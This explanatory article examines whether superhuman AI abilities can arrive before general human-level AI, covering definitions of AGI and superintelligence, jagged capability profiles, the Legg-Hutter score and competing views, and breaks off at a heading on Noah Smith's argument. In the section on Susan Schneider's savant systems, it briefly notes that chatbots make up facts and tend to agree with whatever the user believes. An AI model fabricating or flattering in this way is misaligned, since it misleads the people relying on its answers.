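# Can superhuman AI capabilities arrive before general human-level AI?

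## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and the order usually assumed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the abilities of a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, means a system far above human level on virtually all cognitive tasks. Most forecasts assume that AGI will come before superintelligence, and forecasters mainly disagree about how long the gap will be.

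The AI systems of 2026 fit that sequence badly. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's results a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. Yet when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI, which is an ordinary part of its staff's job, the staff considered none of the results useful. That finding comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR rates the newest models "borderline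 above the bar" at this kind of work.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so theorem-proving is a verifiable task, meaning one whose result can be checked quickly and easily. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether an evaluation is good. This difference explains only part of the odd mix of abilities. It doesn't settle whether a system with that mix is above or below the human level, and such a system doesn't fit well into the usual picture of AI progress.

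### The three-step picture

AI is usually expected to advance in three stages. The first is narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task, such as the chess machine Deep Blue. The second is AGI, and the third is superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this sequence the linear model and reject it.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described what is now called superintelligence as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person and could therefore design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes AI progressing from far below the human baseline to rough parity with it, then to parity with all of humanity combined, and then vastly beyond that. The human-level stage is now called "artificial general intelligence"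 (AGI). According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001.

The usual order follows from the assumption that all intelligences sit on a single scale. Water can't go from 20 degrees to 100 without passing 50, and if intelligence is one quantity like temperature, a machine can't go from below human level to above it without passing through human level. The assumption is about ranking, not speed. Predictions of a sudden "intelligence explosion" rely on it too, Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, because a curve of exploding intelligence needs one quantity on its vertical axis.

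Deep Blue is at the bottom of this scale, below people, even though it beat the world chess champion, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also beat the champion, so the scale mixes how well a system performs with how many different things it can do. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, grades performance separately from generality. It treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who would grade generality in five steps too. When the two are graded separately, a system can advance far in one before it advances much in the other, so it is no longer obvious whether superhuman capabilities or general human-level AI would arrive first.

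### Where the bars stand

AGI here means the typical-person standard given above, unless a source sets another bar. Genewein and colleagues use roughly the same standard. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially every human cognitive task, and acknowledges that no human being meets that standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a third version, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "strict AGI", meaning a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A system can be too capable to count as strict AGI, whereas the other two definitions set only minimums.

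Definitions of superintelligence vary less than definitions of AGI. Nearly all of them include some phrase like "virtually all domains", which excludes systems that outperform people in only one domain. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person could, but it is a narrow system with superhuman performance, not a superintelligence or a small piece of one.

### Capability profiles and jaggedness

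A capability profile replaces the single scale with separate scores for many abilities, each measured relative to some group of people. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then recording the share of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

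On a chart drawn this way, the median person is a flat line by construction, but AI systems are uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports much the same shape for every system it covers. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, working out means to an end and tracking objects that are out of view are among the weakest. The systems differed far more in overall level than in shape, so the stronger ones were not noticeably more even.

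People call this unevenness jaggedness. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits the term "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who used it in 2024. The related term "jagged technological frontier" goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks in that experiment and worsened it on others that looked similar. By November 2026, OpenAI had used "jagged frontier" in the title of a report on its own agents, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

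In the first of two examples Metz gives, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in the summer of 2025. In the second, a few months later, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Developers have since fixed many such blunders, and one trick question wouldn't mean much on its own. The contrast with the olympiad result matters more because in people, as Karpathy observed, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated". An olympiad medal is therefore excellent evidence that a person knows a car has to be at the garage to be repaired. That inference fails with a language model, and users often can't tell in advance where it will fail.

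Jaggedness, however, is measured against human abilities. If a machine's abilities were the baseline instead, human abilities would look jagged. People have very small working memories, do arithmetic slowly and forget most of what they learn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list such limits to argue that human cognition is one uneven profile among many possible ones.

Nearly every dispute about the order of arrival involves one weak area in the profile, long-horizon agency. This is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over days or longer, choosing subgoals and recovering from errors. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long multi-step work, but they add that researchers still have to demonstrate the link.

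"Agency" here refers to the ability to run a long project, which is different from the ability to finish long tasks. Somebody who can finish any three-day assignment can't necessarily run a three-year project. A common measure of the ability to finish long tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

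Engineers can make up some of the shortfall with a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it memory, tools, plans, checks and repeated attempts. It is then unclear how much of the resulting ability to credit to the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the model together with its built-in tools. They concede that this makes a model's intelligence depend on what surrounds it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

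### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom

"Superhuman" has no meaning until someone names a task and a human baseline. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up the scores, and no fixed budget of time and resources for the comparison. A statement that a system performs "at the level of a human" therefore lacks a reference point until its author specifies these things.

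Whether the 2025 systems were superhuman at olympiad mathematics depends on whom they are compared with. They solved five problems out of six, which is far beyond a typical adult, so they were superhuman by that standard. They were not superhuman compared with the best individual if any contestant solved all six. An organised group is even harder to beat, because it can pool its members' solutions and needs only one person to solve each problem.

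Published scales use different human baselines. In the Levels of AGI scheme, "superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans, so the baseline is the best individual, not a group. Burnell and colleagues set the top of their main scale at the 99th percentile of their sample, partly because nobody can estimate the maximum with much confidence. They also require that the people have the same tools as the machine. Some authors set the bar for superintelligence well above any individual, and Genewein and colleagues require a system to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts. In a headline, "superhuman AI" could have any of these meanings.

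### Three questions in one

"Can superhuman AI come before human-level AI?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

The easiest question is whether some abilities can become superhuman before a machine has general human-level ability. Some did long ago, and nobody in the debate disputes this. Bostrom himself pointed to calculators and chess programs, and the theorems of 2026 are a much more impressive example.

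Whether superintelligence itself can come before AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI is a minimum standard, the answer is close to no, because a system far better than people at virtually everything is also at least as good as a typical person at most things. It would therefore reach AGI first or reach both at once. Whether there would be a noticeable gap between the two remains open, as does what the system would look like in the meantime. With strict AGI, however, a machine could become superintelligent without ever having behaved like a normal human, because its strengths would be far beyond the human range by the time its last weakness was gone.

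Another question is whether AI could change science, the economy or the balance of power more than any human organisation could, while still falling short of AGI. Superhuman abilities don't guarantee such effects. Pocket calculators were much faster than people at arithmetic but, as Metz remarks, did not replace accountants, since most jobs consist of many tasks and a machine that does one of them leaves the rest. However, AI might have these effects without being superintelligent, because people or scaffolds might supply whatever it lacks. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, AI was already having a sizeable effect in the same season that METR's staff were rejecting evaluations designed by AI.

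Confusing these leads to two mistakes. One is to treat AlphaFold as evidence that superintelligence can arrive without AGI coming first. The other is to assume that the large consequences won't come before AGI, because a superintelligence would, almost by definition, also be an AGI.

### Four views of the order

Four views of the matter have serious defenders:

- Human-level generality must come first. Superhuman skill in particular fields is real, on this view, but superintelligence requires breadth, and AGI is the point at which breadth arrives.
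- AI will never pass through a human-like stage. Its profile will stay strange all the way up, so there will be no moment at which it resembles an ordinary person.
- Language models are superhuman already, because no person knows so many subjects or works so fast.
- Superhuman services can arrive without a general agent, as many specialised systems that between them do what people imagine a superintelligence doing.

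Some of the disagreement is verbal and goes away once the parties say which threshold they mean by AGI, but a good deal of it is substantive. They disagree about how much to infer from narrow machines that beat people decades ago, how many of the newer superhuman claims hold up against a demanding baseline, and whether long-horizon agency is an essential part of intelligence or a component that people and software can add from outside. They also disagree about whether the gaps in AI systems' abilities are closing, which determines how long a system could stay uneven while its strongest abilities kept improving.

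## The view that human-level generality must come first

People who think AGI must come before superintelligence give two arguments. The first is that this order follows from what the two terms mean. The second comes from Nick Bostrom, who accepts that narrow machines will outdo people at more and more tasks, but argues that the consequences people associate with superintelligence begin only when a machine is general.

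### The argument from meaning

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a machine with human-level general intelligence as one that has common sense and can learn, reason and plan effectively across many kinds of problem. He defines a superintelligence as one that outdoes people by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book). AGI requires only typical human performance on most cognitive tasks, so every superintelligence is also an AGI, and the first superintelligence can't appear before the first AGI.

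This argument works even if intelligence isn't a single quantity like temperature. It needs only a list of tasks and two pass marks, one higher than the other. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay, criticizes Bostrom for sometimes treating intelligence as the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, and sometimes as a quantity measurable on one dimension. The first conception is enough for this argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that there is no single scale weakens predictions of how quickly a machine would get from human level to far above it more than it weakens this argument.

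The argument depends on the words "virtually all", and Bostrom hasn't always used them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he required a superintelligence to excel in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. But a later chapter of the 2014 book mentions only "many very general cognitive domains". Since "many" can be fewer than "most", a machine could be superhuman in many general domains and worse than an ordinary person in even more of them. It would then be a superintelligence by the looser definition without being an AGI.

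It is also unclear whether any machine could meet the strict definition. People think much faster than they can speak or write, whereas computers can send out results about as fast as they compute them. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) suggests that human emotional intelligence may be a product of this limit on communication, in which case a machine without the limit might never acquire it. If many human abilities were like this, superintelligence in the strict sense would never arrive, so it would be trivially true that it can't arrive first. A few such abilities would make little difference, because "virtually all" allows for exceptions.

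### What a general machine could replace

In his second argument, Bostrom expects software to beat people at a growing range of specific tasks and to be very useful, but he thinks further profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people at every kind of task.

One reason is that programs are easy to copy. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics, Bostrom gives this as one reason to expect human-level machines to have profound consequences. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) adds that each copy could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. A copy of a machine that can do any desk job is an additional worker that could do AI research, whereas a copy of a chess program can only play chess.

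Genewein and colleagues take this further in *From AGI to ASI*. If individual AI systems stopped improving at around human level while computing power and software efficiency kept growing, developers could run perhaps millions of AGIs within a few years. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of these AGIs might reach superintelligence through numbers alone. They leave open which problems such groups could solve. Greater numbers clearly wouldn't help much with some tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, points out that ten people searching the internet for one fact would find it only a bit faster than one person.

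Bottlenecks are another reason to think generality matters. A narrow machine leaves part of the job to people, whose speed then limits the whole job. If software did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time, and improving the software's share would not shorten it further. Only a machine that could also do the last tenth would remove that limit.

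However, a tenfold speed-up would be an enormous change, and it would come before any machine could substitute for people in all kinds of work. Similarly, Bostrom himself allows that runaway self-improvement might start with a system that is below human level in most respects but has a special talent for coding and AI research. That system would have to become general before it became superintelligent, but the decisive event would have happened while it was still narrow. The substitution argument gives good reason to expect a general machine to have vast consequences, but it doesn't show that narrower machines can't have them.

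### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

*From AGI to ASI*, whose fourteen authors nearly all work at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent definitions of the two milestones. It defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as AI that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The ASI definition excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

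Bostrom compares a superintelligence with the best individual minds, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field, spending ten years on a single problem, for a total of at least 200,000 years of expert work. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

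The imaginary experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. This restriction keeps the human baseline from rising as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Experts with 2010 technology couldn't do that in ten years. The paper also considers a "human obsolescence" test, based on whether people could still add anything to the system's performance, but keeps the comparison with experts.

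The gap between AGI and ASI, as Genewein and colleagues define them, is very wide. They mention a machine that would fall well inside it, one that performs at the level of a human expert across a broad set of tasks but no higher, and say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. No person is an expert in medicine, law, engineering and most other fields, so such a machine would have a wider range than anyone alive, even if it never beat a specialist at the specialist's own work. *Four Phases of AGI*, a forum post, likewise objects that the usual two terms leave out everything in between, and adds a "moderately superhuman" phase.

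An ASI in this scheme can also be a collective of millions of AI instances working in parallel. In 2003 Bostrom did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because they are too loosely integrated to be intellects. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. If a collective of AIs does count as one system, the argument from meaning applies to the collective, whose members might each fall short of AGI.

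The paper also expects the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. Unlike a median person, the first AGI would have some abilities far beyond the human range, while its weaker abilities would have only just become good enough on enough tasks. The date of AGI would then depend on how fast the weak abilities improved, and superhuman results from the strong ones could come years earlier. This concession keeps the order of the milestones but gives up the idea that AI reaches human level at everything before it exceeds human level at anything important.

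### The Legg-Hutter score

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) doesn't specify exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins. It treats both as regions on a continuum taken from a theoretical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

The measure applies to any agent, meaning anything that receives observations, takes actions and collects rewards. An environment is a small world with a goal built into it, such as a game of chess or a series of bets on coin tosses. The rewards in each environment can add up to at most 1, and the agent's expected total there is its value, V. The score combines these values across every environment that a computer could simulate:

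$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of all environments. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another gets about a billionth of the weight.

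Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Anyone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but an intelligent agent wouldn't bet on it. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

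Deep Blue gets a very low score. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little in any other. Playing even better chess wouldn't help much, because that weight limits how much the game can add to the total. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. An agent can score far above people only by doing well in a very wide range of environments, which is the formal counterpart of the view that superintelligence requires breadth.

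The environments that determine the score needn't be the ones people care about. Suppose one environment has a weight of 1/4 and two others have weights of 1/8 each. An agent that earns everything in the first and nothing elsewhere scores 1/4, and so does an agent that earns everything in the other two and nothing elsewhere, though they have no ability in common. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that agents with similar scores can have very different capability profiles. A machine could therefore pass the human score without reaching the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and could still be very bad at many things that ordinary people do. Restricting the set to tasks of human interest, an option the paper mentions, would bring the two standards closer together, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

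There are other problems with using the score to settle whether human-level generality must come first. No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate the score of a person or an AI system. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and different weights could rank the same agents differently. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. The score precisely defines a continuum of general ability and shows why a chess machine is near the bottom, but it isn't evidence that real systems will pass through a human-like stage as their general ability increases.

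### How long the interval would be

The argument from meaning is compatible with a gap of thirty years between AGI and superintelligence, and with no gap at all.

Suppose there are ten equally important abilities, that AGI requires the median human level in six of them, and that superintelligence requires far exceeding human ability in nine. A machine that far exceeds human ability in five and is far below the median in the other five is neither. If its developers bring one weak ability up to the median, it becomes an AGI, and superintelligence may still be a long way off. But if a new training method raises four of the weak abilities far above the human level at once, the machine becomes an AGI and a superintelligence at the same time, so no AGI would have existed before the first superintelligence.

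Bostrom, the best-known defender of the usual sequence, has long expected the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence to be short. In 2003 he wrote that getting to human level looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the last step might take days. In his 2014 book, he compares progress to a train that probably won't stop at "Humanville Station" but "swoosh right by".

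*Four Phases of AGI* gives reasons for expecting a longer wait. Large corporations and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people, so a machine that can compete with one person may be many orders of magnitude short of competing with a whole society. The post cites Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would match the processing power of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2050. Shortages of data, hardware or electricity could add to the delay. Part of the disagreement is over which end point to measure to, since beating the best individual is much easier than beating an organisation.

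Both estimates start from a machine at roughly human level. If the first AGI is already superhuman on many tasks, the relevant time is how long its weakest abilities take to go from ordinary to far beyond human. Neither Bostrom's argument about self-improvement nor a count of employees helps much in estimating that.

Even a long interval might be hard to detect. Genewein and colleagues admit that directly testing for ASI, as they define it, would be completely impractical, because large organisations of experts would have to work for years to provide a comparison. They add that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks.

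## The view that AI will never pass through a human-like stage

Susan Schneider thinks AI will never go through a human-like stage, because its mix of strengths and weaknesses will differ from a person's however capable it becomes. This contradicts the usual view that AI will become like people before it becomes better than them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider, and also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which AI could reach a human level. Schneider's claim is much easier to defend than the claim that no such scale exists.

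### Schneider's savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) argues against what she calls the Standard View. On this view, developers first build a strict AGI that performs just like a normal person, which then rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. Schneider shares the worry that people might get only one chance to control a superintelligence, but denies that a strict AGI has to come first.

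Schneider distinguishes general intelligence from human-like intelligence. She defines a general intelligence as one that combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses do this, and she argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT now do it too. Yet chatbots are very unlike people. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. Schneider calls them savant systems because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits.

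Even if developers fixed all the deficits, the chatbot would still write far faster than anyone can and draw on much of the internet, so it wouldn't perform like a normal human. It would have to be "dumbed down" to become a strict AGI, and developers have no reason to do that just to satisfy a definition. If it kept improving instead, it could become a superintelligence without ever having been a strict AGI.

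Makers of companion chatbots might have a commercial reason to make them reply more slowly and hide some of their knowledge. But this would only disguise the chatbots' abilities, and AI can progress without such products.

The argument is sound, but it weakens the case for the usual order less than it seems to, because it works only if the definition of AGI sets a maximum. Genewein and colleagues set only a minimum, so they and Schneider could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

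*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) used "savant" more narrowly, for any software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, including a pocket calculator. Its example of a superintelligence is a system that outperforms people in 17 of 20 domains. By that standard, a very strong machine with a few persistent weaknesses would be a superintelligence, though Schneider, who describes a superintelligence as outsmarting people in every way, might call it a savant.

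### The argument that there is no single scale

Schneider's argument would work even if intelligence were a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that it isn't:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
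3. To turn all this into one number, somebody has to sort the goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts and choose a rule for combining the results. There is no non-arbitrary way to do this.
4. So there is no single scale of intelligence, and no human-level point on it that AI must cross.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if one scoring model rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result. Giving the most weight to whatever people do well doesn't help, because a dolphin could just as reasonably test people on echolocation, which they would fail.

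The Legg-Hutter score is the best-known attempt at principled weights, but its weights depend on program lengths, which vary with the idealised computer chosen to run the programs. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing this reference machine can change how agents compare, although the ranking of the simple agents they examined wasn't very sensitive to it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem: the few environments that take 100 bits or less to describe almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments take more.

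*The Relativity of AGI* supports step 3 with a proof that generality always depends on a chosen mix of tasks, and that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. In the simplest case, a machine that succeeds on exactly 90% of tasks meets a 90% standard, and adding one task that it fails disqualifies it. But any pass mark has borderline cases like this, and exams are still useful. The proof is a reason to name the tasks before claiming that a machine is an AGI, but it doesn't show that the claim must be meaningless once they are named.

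### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the labels "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", and ask how familiar or strange an intelligence is, meaning how closely it resembles typical human intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either.

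A strange intelligence will sometimes fail where people wouldn't. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. That finding challenges some critics' conclusion that classifiers don't learn real concepts at all. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack general intelligence.

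A single bizarre failure or a single triumph doesn't show whether a system has general ability. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such scores may go with a wider set of abilities, but the same link need not hold for models. The chatbots' advice to walk to the repair shop and the olympiad result of 2025 therefore each prove little on their own. A long and varied run of failures would be stronger evidence, and would matter a great deal to anyone thinking of giving the system a job.

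Giving people and machines the same test is more informative than collecting examples of machines' blunders. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and the player has to avoid pointless searches. On the hard picture version, eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 from memory. People who could see their past moves scored about 0.98, so the difficulty for people was remembering. The models could see every past move, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 on one version when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information.

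Eleven people is a small sample, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. Still, people and models had trouble with different parts of the same task, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. They argue that human intelligence was never general, because evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people don't notice their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

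The proposed alternative goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. Such a system doesn't have to be good at tax law today if it can quickly become better than any tax lawyer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have rejected the premise. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are mostly addressing different questions, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues what it can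 do in a lifetime.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to beat generalists, because resources are limited and training on one task can harm performance on another. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task. But they accept that a broad system might do as well by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. This makes the prediction hard to test, because a broad model that beat all the specialists could count as a collection of specialists.

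Measuring learning speed doesn't avoid the weighting problem. If one system learns languages faster and another learns to drive faster, someone still has to decide which skill counts for more. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined. SAI is a stricter standard than AGI, so a system that met it would also be an AGI, given time to learn. The proposal may be a better goal for research, but it gives no reason to think that superhuman ability across the board could come before human-level ability.

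### Whether correlated abilities restore the scale

The choice of weights matters less if abilities are positively correlated, because most sensible weightings will then rank systems in nearly the same order. People's scores on different cognitive tests are positively correlated, and a single factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

On standard benchmarks, language models' abilities are even more closely correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, and correcting for release date reduced the figure to 77%. The factor's share also fell from 92% among models released in the year to March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following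 six months, which Krakauer attributes to developers starting to specialise. Each of those groups contained only seven models, so the decline is uncertain. The evidence for the general factor itself is stronger, because Haznitrama and colleagues also found one, using 156 models and ten benchmarks.

A rough scale for comparing language models with each other is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't follow that people have a place on it. Engine power correlates with top speed among cars and among boats, but nobody can work out a boat's speed from a chart of cars. Similarly, a model and a person with the same mathematics score may differ enormously in everything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in an AI, even when researchers give it in exactly the standard way. Krakauer's five benchmarks also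 leave out long-horizon agency, the ability most in dispute.

### Human level without human likeness

Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that if there were a scale, AI would have to pass the human level on it. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, though not necessarily by the same path. Similarly, a machine that was far better than people at some things and far worse at others could match them overall, which would make it human-level but not human-like. They object that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

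*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated April Fools' Day, shows the danger of concluding too much from the ambiguity of "human-level". It "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a person, arguing that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it might refer to height, weight, volume or some more complicated formula. But a cargo ship is larger than a person by all of these measures, so nobody has to choose between them. The choice does matter for a lamp post, which is taller than a person but much thinner. Present AI systems are more like the lamp post, because they are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

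The AGI Friday blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend the idea of AGI. It defines AGI as the point when people can no longer find ways that AI is less capable than they are. That point may be hard to date, like the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but it would still come. But the post also says that chimpanzees may be smarter than adult humans in a few specific ways, which suggests that a standard with no exceptions is too strict.

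Burnell and colleagues show how to set a threshold without putting all abilities on a single scale. One of their example profiles is a system that scores above the human median in each of ten faculties, which can be checked without weighing memory against reasoning. Some choices are still arbitrary, because someone has to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. A system also fails if it scores at or below the median in just one faculty, however well it does in the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a 2025 study that used a similar standard, and the AI systems in that study failed because their profiles were uneven.

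AI will probably never pass through a human-like stage, because it already far exceeds typical people in some respects and developers are very unlikely to remove those abilities.

The claim that AI will never pass through a human-level stage needs more support. Arbitrary weights make the date of AGI uncertain, and two reasonable lists of tasks might give dates years apart. But on any one list, the argument that every superintelligence is also an AGI still applies. To avoid human level entirely, AI would have to stay worse than a typical person at many things, however good it became at the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI have different architectures. AI will still count as an AGI if those advantages are few, and it will be neither an AGI nor a superintelligence if they are many.

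## The view that breadth and speed already make language models superhuman

Some people think superhuman AI has already arrived. They argue that language models reason about as well as a capable person, and that adding a computer's memory and speed produces something no person can match. Models clearly have more breadth and speed than anyone alive, but whether this makes them superhuman overall is much less certain.

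### Who holds this view

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, presents the most cautious version of this view in *On Jagged AGI* (2025). He gave o3, then OpenAI's newest model, a single vague request about a mail-order cheese shop. In under two minutes it wrote slogans and chose the best one, researched the web, drafted marketing and financial plans, designed a logo and built a demonstration website. But o3 also failed a riddle that asks how a surgeon can see an injured boy and say "I can operate on this boy", which needs no explanation. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the solution to a famous riddle in which the surgeon can't operate.

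Mollick called this mixture "jagged AGI", meaning AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that human experts often have to work out where to trust it. He said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI in any stricter sense. In November 2026 he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable 5.2 is far more capable than o3, so the term covers a wide range of systems.

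People at OpenAI have made bolder claims. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, thinks society may have entered an AGI era without fully noticing, because most people have got used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived (reported in The Washington Times, 2025). Both men work for a company that sells these models, and neither gives as full an argument as the economics blogger Noah Smith.

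### Smith's argument

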